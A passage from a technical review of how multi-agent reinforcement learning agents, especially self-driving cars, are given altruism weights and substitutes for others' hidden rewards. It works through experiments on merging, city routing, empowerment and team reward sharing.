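| Setting | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on others when changing lanes | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
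| Desired gap to the vehicle ahead | 13.5 m | 27 m | 81 m |
| Hardest braking they will force on the car behind | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Maximum acceleration | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

Valiente and colleagues carefully distinguish selfishness from aggression. They point out that a person may drive cautiously for purely selfish reasons, to protect himself. But none of their simulated drivers is like this. The aggressive drivers are also the selfish ones, and the conservative drivers count others as much as themselves, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of disposition from that of driving style. Style probably matters more, since a vehicle can merge into an 81-metre gap without any help. (In the main 2021 experiment, all human drivers wanted gaps of 13.5 metres at this speed, however altruistic they were.)

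Valiente and colleagues first compared altruistic and selfish self-driving cars as the human drivers around them became more aggressive. The advantage of altruism grew, both with two self-driving cars and with four. It grew more when drivers became more aggressive in their speed and following distance than in their lane changes, perhaps because these scenarios involve more speeding up and slowing down than changing lanes.

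### Training with one kind of driver and testing with another

The next experiment tested how well altruistic cars cope with drivers they didn't meet in training. Valiente and colleagues used two tasks, helping a human-driven vehicle merge and helping it reach an exit, and four kinds of traffic: all aggressive, all moderate, all conservative, and a mixture in which each driver's type was random. They trained cars in each of the eight combinations and tested them in all eight.

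They scored each pairing by its adaptation error:

error = 2/3 × percentage of episodes with a crash + 1/3 × percentage shortfall from the maximum distance

Cars that crash in 3% of episodes and cover 90% of the maximum distance have an error of 5.3%, with crashes contributing 2 points and lost distance 3.3. The weights favour safety less than they seem to, because one extra crash per hundred episodes adds only as much to the error as losing 2% of the maximum distance. Few passengers would accept that exchange. Fortunately, Valiente and colleagues also report crashes and distance separately.

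Cars did best in the conditions they had trained in. Those trained to help with merging could also help with exits, and vice versa. Cars that had trained among conservative drivers and then met aggressive ones did worst. Valiente and colleagues suggest that these cars had learned to rely on people to make room and never learned to control the traffic.

Cars that trained among moderate drivers or the mixture adapted best. In both settings, drivers sometimes left them enough room and sometimes the cars had to create it. The result is encouraging because the mixture comes closest to a road where drivers' dispositions are unknown. But cars trained only among moderate drivers had never met drivers with different dispositions, so their success probably doesn't depend on telling generous drivers from selfish ones. It may come from a policy that works reasonably well with both.

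*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), a book chapter about the same project, describes how the cars learned to behave with each type of driver. With aggressive drivers, the guide car slows down and holds back the queue. With moderate drivers, it brakes briefly, then speeds up again. With conservative drivers, it accelerates because the other vehicle already has enough room.

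The chapter presents these three behaviours as different policies, learned in different traffic. If so, the training adapted to each population, and no car had to work out whom it was dealing with, even though the results look like a car judging its neighbours and giving up only as much as it must. A single policy that behaved in all three ways would be much better evidence of such judgement.

Cars already trained to help with a merge learned to help with an exit faster than cars starting from scratch, and ended up about equally good at it. This transfer would save training time, but it doesn't show how the cars would treat an unfamiliar driver.

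### A filter for dangerous actions

Valiente and colleagues also added a safety filter. When the policy chooses an action, the filter simulates the next few steps and estimates how soon the car would hit each nearby vehicle. If any collision would happen too soon, the filter rejects the action and takes the policy's next choice that passes. If every action fails, it picks the least dangerous one. During training, the rejected action earns a penalty, so the policy learns to avoid it.

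The filter doesn't always choose the safest action, because a car that did so might slow everyone down. It only has to predict where vehicles will be in the next few moments, which is much easier than working out each driver's SVO.

The table shows the percentage of episodes with a crash, as reported in the chapter.

| Version | Aggressive drivers | Moderate drivers | Conservative drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
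| Main 2021 experiment | 21.3% | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| Actor-critic version | 14.8% | 9.4% | 1.1% |
| Companion version | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 2022 version with safety filter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2022 version with only one altruistic car | 24.1% | 17.4% | 2.3% |

The methods in the first four rows are all altruistic, yet their crash rates among aggressive drivers differ by a factor of about 100. The companion version did far better than the main one, apparently largely because of its network. The 2022 version did better still, but it changed the learning method as well as adding the filter, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

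The last two rows are the best evidence in the project that altruism itself matters, although the merge bonus still complicates the comparison. With aggressive drivers, adding three more altruistic cars reduced the crash rate from 24.1% to 0.2%. With conservative drivers, there was little left to improve because a single altruist already avoided crashes in almost 98% of episodes.

Considerate traffic was slower than aggressive traffic. In the 2022 version, the average distance travelled was 397 metres with aggressive drivers and 281 metres with conservative ones, who accelerate slowly and keep long gaps. A designer who measured only distance would conclude that aggressive drivers were better to share the road with.

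### Drivers who decide whether to yield

In all these experiments, a human driver's disposition had little direct effect on whether they let someone in. *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) simulated drivers whose disposition did directly affect this. Here the learning car is the one on the slip road. Some drivers in the nearest lane give way to it and others don't. The car has no information about which drivers will give way, and observes only gaps, speeds and its own position.

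The reward uses an SVO angle to balance the car's own performance against that of the vehicles directly ahead of and behind it in its target lane. If the car is slower than the vehicle behind, it receives a penalty proportional to the difference in speed. The penalty for merging at 20 metres per second in front of a vehicle doing 26 is therefore six times the penalty for merging at 25. This difference captures more of what bothers the other driver than the car's speed alone does.

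Poots reports that a car trained at 45° matched or beat earlier systems on collisions. It also avoided near misses and antisocial manoeuvres, which judging a system only on crashes would not discourage. This is a better test of hidden dispositions, because the car's plan may fail if it wrongly expects a driver to yield. But the test traffic was friendlier than the training traffic, with a quarter of the drivers in the nearest lane uncooperative rather than half. The experiment also had only one altruistic car, so it does not show whether several would coordinate.

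### Recorded traffic and real people

Toghi et al. and Valiente et al. both acknowledge that they used neither real drivers nor models learned from real driving data. Later researchers have used both, but mostly to answer other questions.

*Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023) applied a reinforcement-learning method based on SVO to recorded driving at junctions without traffic lights. The method reproduced the paths people took more accurately than behaviour cloning, which trains a program to copy recorded actions directly. SVO also described interactions between vehicles better than measures such as speed. This is good evidence that SVO captures something about how people drive, but it doesn't show that a more altruistic car would make a junction work better, because the recordings don't include how drivers would have responded if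 the car had acted differently.

In *Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), 14 people each drove through 20 scenarios in a simulator, where they could respond to a computer-controlled car. They went straight across a junction while the car, coming the other way, tried to turn left across their path. The experimenters compared a socially aware program for the car with one that ignored the interaction. The socially aware program tries to identify the other driver's orientation, which is a different approach from leaving that orientation unknown. Fourteen people are also too few to represent the range of human drivers, and adding more scenarios per person would not change that.

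The largest tests on real roads had another purpose, which was to save energy by smoothing out waves of braking. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to do this using journeys recorded on the I-24 motorway in Tennessee and replayed in a one-lane simulation. Each car saw the speed and distance of the vehicle in front and had some information about traffic further ahead. When 4% of vehicles used the controller, fuel consumption fell by more than 15% on journeys with a lot of stopping and starting. The benefit persisted when the simulated drivers could change lanes.

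*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a November 2022 test in which Jang and colleagues ran learned controllers on 100 vehicles on I-24 in Nashville. It was the largest field test of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. Like the guide car, a smoothing car can help the drivers behind it by controlling its own speed, without knowing their preferences. But smoothing traffic is easier than merging, because the smoothing car doesn't have to give up its place. The test therefore supports the idea that learned driving can work among real people, but it is weaker evidence on whether a reward for altruism would produce cooperation among them.

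### Altruism across a whole city

Other researchers have moved from merging, which takes a few seconds, to route choice, where a car may delay drivers it never meets. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* tested its social reward on a small network with two routes. Drivers on the shorter route must give way to cars on the slightly longer one, which can therefore hold them up.

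*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) tested a similar reward, also based on the marginal cost to other drivers, on the road networks of real cities. In Ingolstadt, when 40% of vehicles were self-driving and selfish, the other vehicles' journeys took 1.7% longer. With the social reward, they took 1.1% longer. On a 20-minute trip, this reduces the delay from about 20 seconds to 13. The benefit was consistent across cities and shares of self-driving cars.

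The improvement was small, and the altruistic cars still left other road users slightly worse off. When the researchers gave the social part of the reward more weight, the system did not reach the performance they wanted. To make the method practical with more cars, they calculated the marginal cost only for the cars whose choices affect traffic most.

Such models usually assume that human drivers are selfish. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) analyses congestion at a bottleneck where self-driving cars can be partly altruistic and human drivers can have any SVO, including a competitive one. The merging experiments included no driver who would close a gap out of spite.

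Altruism may also be unnecessary in some traffic. Where self-interest already leads to a good outcome, a designer doesn't need to measure other drivers' preferences. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) investigates whether self-interested cars with a simple reward can learn behaviour that benefits the traffic as a whole, and cites evidence of this "collective rationality" in real traffic of human-driven cars and trucks.

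## What can replace the others' rewards when those are hidden too?

Most of the social terms described so far, apart from those based on measures such as speed, use the other agents' true rewards. A training program can copy these rewards from a simulator, but nobody can observe them on a real road.

Researchers have tried four substitutes. All of them do without the others' rewards, but each needs some other information.

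| What stands in for the others' rewards | What the method still needs |
|---|---|
| The reward the agent would get in their place | What the others observe and do, and rewards that come from the same events |
| How many options they have | Their movements or their policies |
| How much the agent affects their actions | Their actions |
| An average over what they might want | A list of possible goals, with a probability for each |

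### Judging others by one's own experience

A driver who dislikes braking hard can guess that other drivers dislike it too. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) builds this kind of guess into a learning agent. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and another creature have swapped places. The agent values this state using its own estimates of future reward, then takes a weighted average, with weight β on the value of its real situation and 1 − β on the value of the imaginary one. The altruism weight w is therefore roughly (1 − β)/β.

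In one test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random, and either could harm the other in a collision. The robot earned a point for every step until the cat harmed it. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger and let them survive longer. Robots with a lower β learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. Their reward included no penalty for hurting cats, and they had learned only that collisions were bad for robots.

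In another test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 to the taker, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4, while a split of five and four would be worth 7.4 in total. The split was most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues had to program the swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight. The bigger problem is that tastes differ. A robot may like being plugged into a wall socket, but a cat won't. It is safer to generalise about physical harm, so they suggest a variant that would count only negative rewards.

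### Self-referenced social preferences

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, kept the usual social terms and replaced only the rewards that go into them. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. The agent then feeds another agent's observations and action into the same model. If eating an apple earned the agent 1 point, the model should predict about 1 point when another agent eats one. Observations in these games are centred on the observing agent, so the same event looks similar from every agent's position.

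An agent that spends all its time cleaning could forget how much reward an apple gives, so the program stores each agent's own rewarded moments and keeps training the model on them. It also keeps the social term off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

Each agent also keeps a running total for every other agent, like the one Hughes and colleagues used for inequity aversion:

new total = k × old total + estimated reward

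The total covers only the past, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although apples are about to grow for it. An optional look-ahead corrects for this:

score = running total + (1 − γ)/(1 − k) × γV

Here γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. V comes from the agent's own critic, a network that estimates future reward, applied to what the other agent now observes. The fraction puts past and future rewards on the same scale. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a running total of 10 and a predicted future of 100, which the fraction reduces to 10. Suppose an agent that has been eating has a total of 4 and a cleaner has 0, but the critic predicts 30 for the eater and 60 for the cleaner. The look-ahead adds about 3 to the eater's total and 6 to the cleaner's, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 1.

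These scores can go into the agent's reward, like the social terms in earlier sections, or the reward can stay selfish while the scores affect how the agent learns from it. Normally, the learning method makes an action more likely if the outcome is better than the critic predicted. Mohamed and colleagues also calculate this difference between outcome and prediction for every other agent, then add the average, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own difference. If cleaning went 0.2 worse than predicted for the cleaner but 0.3 better on average for the others, a weight of 2 gives −0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the agent becomes more likely to clean. The program first rescales all these differences to a common range, so a weight of 2 here doesn't mean w = 2.

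### Three games with hidden rewards

Mohamed and colleagues compared self-referenced agents with selfish agents and with agents that received everyone's true rewards. They tried three social terms: benevolence (which adds the others' average outcome), a weighting by SVO angle, and inequity aversion. They tuned each method on up to three random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight new seeds.

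In their version of Escape Room with five agents, a door opens only if at least three agents pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent at the open door gets 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents got about zero, because pulling the lever only helps other agents. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead reached 17, as did agents with true rewards. Benevolent agents that used their estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7.

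Some versions needed the look-ahead. Agents that never get through the door are never rewarded for exiting, so their reward model predicts no reward for others who get through. The critic still rates some positions higher than others, and this was enough to start cooperation. The method also needs careful tuning. At least one of 16 self-referenced variants reached the best total for every group size tested from two to twelve, but only two or three did with five or more agents.

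Clean Up is the river-and-orchard game described earlier, here with five agents. The table gives the main results.

| Social term | Others' rewards | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolence, in the update | Estimated | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 178 | 96 |
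| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | Estimated | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards gathered the most of any method tuned for the total harvest, but their two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them got no apples. Their Nash welfare isn't zero because the formula adds 1 to every return before taking the geometric mean. The inequity-averse agents with estimates gathered 12% less and shared both the apples and the work almost evenly. The uncertainty on the larger harvest is ±289 apples, so the 12% difference could be chance, but the difference in Nash welfare is far too large to be.

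The table doesn't quite show that estimated rewards work better than true ones, because only the self-referenced agents in this comparison had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their harvest. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem much better off than one that is cleaning, so strongly inequity-averse agents stop eating. Results from other group sizes are mixed. With three agents, inequity aversion worked better with true rewards, by 820 apples to 664. With seven, estimates worked better, by 1,069 to 345, even without the look-ahead.

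In Commons Harvest, seven agents must leave enough apples uneaten for the patches to regrow, and can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target. Benevolent self-referenced agents gathered 416 apples, about twice as many as selfish ones, and on average ate them about four times later in the episode. Agents that used the others' true rewards did better, gathering 657 apples under benevolence and 744 under the SVO term. The reward model was weakest in this game because it relied on image features that the policy had learned for another purpose, and because the beam penalty dominated its training.

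The extra apples again went to very few agents. Under benevolence with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and Nash welfare was only 6, compared with 36 for the self-referenced agents. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because agents that ignored one another and only had their own reward rescaled scored 42.

Across the three games, benevolence generally worked better in the policy update, and inequity aversion worked better in the reward. An inequity-averse agent can learn to avoid being ahead if being ahead lowers its reward. In the update, being ahead only changes how much the agent learns from the others' surprises, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The update method also averages over the other agents, so the effect of helping any one of them shrinks as the group grows. In Escape Room, benevolent agents using this method reached 93% of the best total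 with five agents and 0% with twelve.

In Escape Room, estimates can also spread a burden over time. In every successful group, the same three agents lost a point in each episode while the other two gained 10. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced the value of the agent's own gains when it had been ahead. With inequity aversion, the agents shared the lever in all eight runs, and even the worst-off gained 1.27 per episode. The group's total per episode fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents couldn't tell whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, so exactly three pulled it then in only 18% of episodes. In a smaller test, a shared ledger of true returns didn't fix this.

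### When agents see less or want different things

In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated two of the games with each agent seeing only the 15 by 15 cells around it. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the update still gathered about 1,280 apples in Clean Up. The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead gathered none, although they had shared very well earlier.

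The failure came from the look-ahead rather than the reward estimates, which still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or more. Removing the look-ahead raised the harvest from nothing to 111 apples. Agents with true rewards harvested nothing when the look-ahead was added, compared with 573 apples for the best-tuned version without it. The critic had to estimate another agent's future rewards from a view of an unfamiliar part of the map, and inequity-averse agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Agents with memory partly recovered, harvesting about 400 apples.

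In a further test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, so self-referenced agents misjudged some of the others' rewards. Even so, they shared more evenly than agents given the others' true rewards. The poorest agent got 101 rather than 1 under benevolence, and 224 rather than 117 under inequity aversion.

This doesn't show that misjudging others is harmless. Agents that saw others' true rewards could have left more apples for the two that valued them most, but didn't. Those two ate about as many apples as everyone else, and so got about twice the return, whichever method the group used. Self-referenced agents therefore lost nothing by missing the difference in how much others valued apples. A harder test would use a social term that responds to this difference when agents can see it.

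The method fails if different events reward different agents. An agent that has only earned points by eating apples can't learn from its own experience that another agent earns them by planting trees. In driving, the method could therefore account for crashes and hard braking, but not for drivers' different destinations.

During training, each agent also receives a full record of what every other agent observed and did, although afterwards its policy uses only its own observations. For cars, this would mean sharing camera feeds, which is plausible within one company's fleet but not with human drivers. Although the agents never saw one another's rewards, Mohamed and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing true returns in trial runs. They would need another way to tune the method if rewards were hidden from the experimenters too.

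### Giving others more options

When another agent's rewards are hidden, a helper can be rewarded for how much choice that agent has. Holding a door open, for example, helps a stranger whether they are going to a meeting or to lunch. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers this way in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, where the agent being helped is called the leader. They argue that most goals are easier to achieve from a position with many reachable futures. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular person's does.

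The simplest measure counts how many states the leader could be in after n steps. This treats a very unlikely state like any other, so a second measure uses entropy:

choice = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each state. If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four places, its choice is 2 bits. If it goes to one of them 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, the count is still four but the entropy is only 0.24 bits. A third measure, immediate choice, looks only at how evenly the leader's policy spreads its next action.

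Franzmeyer and colleagues started with two small grids. In one, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that opens a door. In the other, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow corridor. With a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper opened the door in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second. With a short horizon, it sometimes blocked the corridor and kept the leader from the apple, because a dead end offers few options.

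They also tested an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, which needs access to a simulator. With a horizon of one step, it neither opened the door nor blocked the corridor. With three steps, it opened the door but blocked the corridor, and with twelve it failed at both tasks.

Larger games gave better results. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice became about as useful as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice learned to shield it from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, while its reward changes only when a pursuer catches it.

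However, these larger experiments calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, which an outside observer would have to estimate. Immediate choice is also a strange goal to have for someone. A driver who knows which exit to take has almost no immediate choice, however well the trip is going, and a helper could increase it by making the driver hesitate.

### When one person's options are another's obstacle

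Empowerment, a closely related measure, captures how much a person's actions affect where they end up. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's actions and their future state, meaning how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. A passenger in a taxi that drives around at random could end up in many places, so the entropy is high, but the passenger's empowerment is zero. If the world has no randomness beyond the person's own actions, empowerment equals the entropy measure. Empowerment is hard to calculate in large environments, and researchers including Myers and colleagues (2024) have developed approximations.

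Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to the usual pair of assistant and user. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and trained an assistant to maximise the user's empowerment. Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts. These figures include any drop, however small. Assistants that inferred the user's goal instead disempowered the bystander more often, reaching 96% of layouts when they could freeze the bystander.

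In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant never moved the box, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but it significantly lowered the user's reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

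Replacing others' rewards with their options doesn't remove the altruism weight, because the designer still has to decide how much each person's options count. On a motorway, a car that slows down to give a merging driver more options takes some away from the drivers stuck behind it. People may also not care about many of the things they could control. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) points out that irrelevant features of the environment can affect empowerment.

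### Influence is not welfare

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques et al., 2018) rewards an agent for changing what others do, and describes this as a social form of empowerment. In one version, each agent learns to predict the others' actions. It then predicts how they would have responded if it had acted differently, and receives a reward for the difference its actual choice made. This version needs access only to the others' actions, not to their rewards or policies.

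Agents trained this way earned higher collective returns in social dilemmas than strong baselines, which often failed to learn at all. An agent has influence only if others respond to what it does, and agents that respond to one another may coordinate more easily.

But a reward for influence can be just as high for bullying as for helping. Suppose a merging driver goes ahead 90% of the time if a car opens a gap and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose another driver brakes hard 90% of the time if a car swerves towards it and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the car is equally likely to do either thing, its action carries 0.53 bits of information about the other driver's response in both cases, so both would earn the same reward. Mohamed and colleagues likewise treat influence as a social signal in its own right, not as an estimate of how well others are doing. The good results show that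 influence can help a group coordinate in some games, but they give no reason to expect that influential cars would treat other drivers well.

### Averaging over what others might want

A designer often knows something about what other people want, without knowing which of them will turn up. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider a robot that uses a shared kitchen before other people do. The robot receives its usual reward, multiplied by a constant α₁, at every step. When it finishes, it also receives a share of what the next person can expect:

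final reward = α₁r + γα₂ Σ P(V) × V(s)

Here r is the robot's own reward for the last step and s is the state in which it leaves the kitchen. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone could expect from that state onward, and P(V) is the probability of V. The functions can belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person. The ratio α₂/α₁ is the altruism weight.

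In one example, an agent has to hang up a key that one of five others, each equally likely, will need next. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1. Two of the five can reach the nearest hook, four can reach a second in another room, and all five can reach a third in the common area, which is far away. V is 1 for anyone who can get the key and 0 for anyone else. Choosing the second hook over the first therefore adds 0.4α₂ to the agent's reward, and choosing the third over the second adds another 0.2α₂. With α₁ = 1, the agent used the nearest hook at α₂ = 1, the second at α₂ = 5, and the third at α₂ = 25, where the gain from choosing the third over the second was enough to offset five steps.

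This approach can handle differences between agents that self-reference can't. In one kitchen test, preparing food contaminated the room, and the next user had an allergy. An agent that imagined itself as the next user cleaned up but didn't disinfect, so the next user couldn't cook. An agent that used the next user's own value function also disinfected. In another test, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next user put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person took longer to reach it.

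In the kitchen tests, though, the agent knew the next user's value function exactly, so the tests show that this knowledge is useful but not that an agent can manage without it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic probabilities, and warn that inaccurate ones could lead to harmful behaviour.

An average also hides disagreement. If half the possible users want the window open and half want it shut, the average gives the agent no reason to do either, even though each choice would suit half of them. Rare goals can also dominate the average. A 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 counts for 10, more than a 99% chance of a loss of 5. This is reasonable if the rare goal is to avoid a dangerous allergy, but not if the loss is large only because somebody wrote one value function in larger units.

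The designer can replace the average with the worst case, so that the agent protects whoever would do worst. Another version counts losses compared with the starting state but ignores gains. In a test where six agents took turns with a doll, the first agent left the doll near most of the others when it used the average. When it used the worst case, it left the doll where the furthest agent would have the shortest walk. When it counted only losses, it didn't move the doll, because doing so would have made things worse for one agent.

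All these versions can give the agent a reason never to finish, because any penalty for harming others arrives only at the end. The problem disappears if every step reduces the agent's reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the agent can always finish. The formula also omits harm to what people know or believe, unless a value function accounts for it. For example, if a robot moves the salt without telling anyone, the next cook will search the wrong shelf. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended an existing method to prevent some such harms.

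In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also covered agents that act at the same time, as drivers on a road do, by averaging over possible reward functions at every step. They tested this on two agents that each needed the same key to finish a job. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever w exceeded 1/90 (about 0.011). Letting the second agent use the key first lowered the first agent's reward by 8 and raised the second's by 8, so the first agent did this only when w exceeded 1.

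Any weight between 0.011 and 1 therefore produced the same behaviour, so a designer could misjudge the weight by a large factor without doing any harm. Weights that are too high can still be wasteful. In another test, where the second agent arrived after the first had left, a first agent with a very high weight carried extra materials to the workshop for the second. The first agent lost more reward than the second gained, so their average reward fell.

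## How are the weights chosen in practice?

When a wide range of weights produces the same behaviour, a designer can pick one from the middle. But nobody knows in advance where that range lies, or whether a given task has one. The most direct way to find out is to try many weights, which requires a simulator, a way to score the results and a lot of computing time. Other methods need less trial and error but more information, such as every agent's reward, a full table of payoffs or measurements of people.

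### Trying many weights

Toghi and colleagues trained sets of self-driving cars at SVO angles from 0° to 90°, tested each set on the motorway merge, and kept the angle with the lowest score:

score = ξ × percentage of episodes with a crash + (1 − ξ) × percentage of failed merges

Toghi and colleagues set ξ to 0.5 and found that the best angle lay between pure egoism and pure altruism. In their companion paper on cars that sympathise with human drivers, they varied the coefficients of the reward directly and again got the best results with an intermediate level of altruism. They had predicted that too much altruism would stop the cars from learning basic driving skills. This is plausible, because at 90°, which is pure altruism, a car's reward no longer includes its own driving.

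Toghi and colleagues describe the search as convex optimisation, but the term doesn't fit. Their score is a convex combination of two measures, which only means a weighted average. In convex optimisation, the score must also be a convex function of the angle, so that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Once such a function starts to rise, the search has found the lowest point and can end. Crash rates needn't be convex, and a weighted average of two non-convex measures needn't be either. Suppose the score were 60 at 0°, 55 at 20° and 20 at 40°. A straight line from the first point to the last passes through 40 at 20°, below the actual score of 55, so the function isn't convex. The mistake did no harm here, because Toghi and colleagues tried angles across the whole range. A designer who took the term literally and stopped as soon as the score rose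 could miss a better angle.

The score also contains a value judgement. Toghi and colleagues chose equal weights to avoid emphasising either measure, but the two measures overlap because a failed merge usually ends in a crash. One more failed merge per hundred episodes therefore adds a full point to the score, while one more crash of any other kind adds half a point. An angle that prevented 10 failed merges but caused 15 other crashes would count as an improvement. The score ignores lost time.

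A search can find a good range of angles, but chance prevents it from reliably picking the best angle within that range. With 2,000 test episodes and a failure rate of about 12%, the measured failure rates of two equally good angles could differ by two percentage points. Training the same cars again would add more variation.

Searching also takes a lot of computing time. For the companion paper, Toghi and colleagues spent about 4,650 GPU-hours tuning the neural networks and the reward coefficients together. One full training run took about 33 hours, so the tuning was equivalent to about 140 runs. Trying ten values of φ with ten values of θ, the angle that divides altruism between humans and machines, would take 3,300 hours even with one run per pair. A change in the units or the merge bonus could shift the best angle, and the designer would have to search again.

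In a preliminary test on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues searched for a good angle using one training run instead of a separate run for each angle. They gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° in every episode and let the car observe it, so that a single policy learned to drive at every level of altruism. They then set all the cars to the same angle, measured how many reached their destinations, and repeated this for other angles. The success rate was highest at an intermediate angle. However, the cars had learned in traffic with mixed angles, so cars trained only with others at 40° might drive differently from these cars set to 40°.

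### Raising the weight during training

The best weight for learning may not be the best weight for the finished system. OpenAI dealt with this in OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called "team spirit", written τ, that mixes each hero's own reward with its team's average:

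reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's mean reward

The team's mean includes the hero, so the weight on each teammate is w = τ/(5 − 4τ), which is less than τ when 0 < τ < 1. At τ = 0.8, a teammate counts 44% as much as the hero, and at τ = 1 all five count equally.

OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the team, so it aimed for τ = 1. It started training with a lower τ because sharing rewards makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its own actions worked. Suppose a good move earns a hero 1, while each teammate's reward varies randomly by about 1 for reasons unrelated to that move. At τ = 0, the hero's reward reflects only its own move. At τ = 0.5, the move adds 0.6 to its reward and the teammates add random variation of about 0.2. At τ = 1, the move adds 0.2 and the random variation is about 0.4, twice the effect of the move.

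OpenAI tested several fixed values of τ early in training. It measured progress with a skill rating on which a simple hand-written program scores about 105 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Until the agents reached about 125, τ = 0 worked best. By 150 to 175, agents with τ = 0.5 were learning fastest. OpenAI's researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but this comparison ended too early to test that.

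OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from every hero's reward. At τ = 1, each hero therefore had a weight of 1 on its teammates and −1 on its opponents.

OpenAI also tried choosing one of four values of τ at random for each game and letting the agents observe it, much as Peng and colleagues did with angles. A researcher later discovered that setting 128 learned numbers to zero in the part of the network that handled τ produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the original. OpenAI's researchers didn't know why zeros helped. They believed training had missed the improvement because the change won more games without noticeably raising the reward, which also includes smaller achievements such as gaining gold.

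Raising the weight during training suits a team whose members all want the same thing. If the cars belong to different people, the designer can still start with a low weight to help them learn, but has to choose the final weight.

### Letting training set the weight

Peng and colleagues went on to build a method that adjusts the angle automatically while the cars learn, called coordinated policy optimisation. It repeats these steps:

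1. Each car draws an SVO angle from a bell-shaped distribution. All cars share the same distribution, and the program can adjust its mean and spread.
2. The cars drive, and the program records what each one observed, did and earned.
3. For every action, the program calculates how much better things went than predicted for the car itself, for its neighbourhood, and for the average car on the road.
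4. The program mixes the car's own result with its neighbourhood's, using the car's angle, and makes actions with a good mixed result more likely.
5. It estimates whether slightly higher angles would have produced a policy that was better for the average car. If so, it raises the mean of the distribution, and if lower angles would have been better, it lowers it. It adjusts the spread in the same way.

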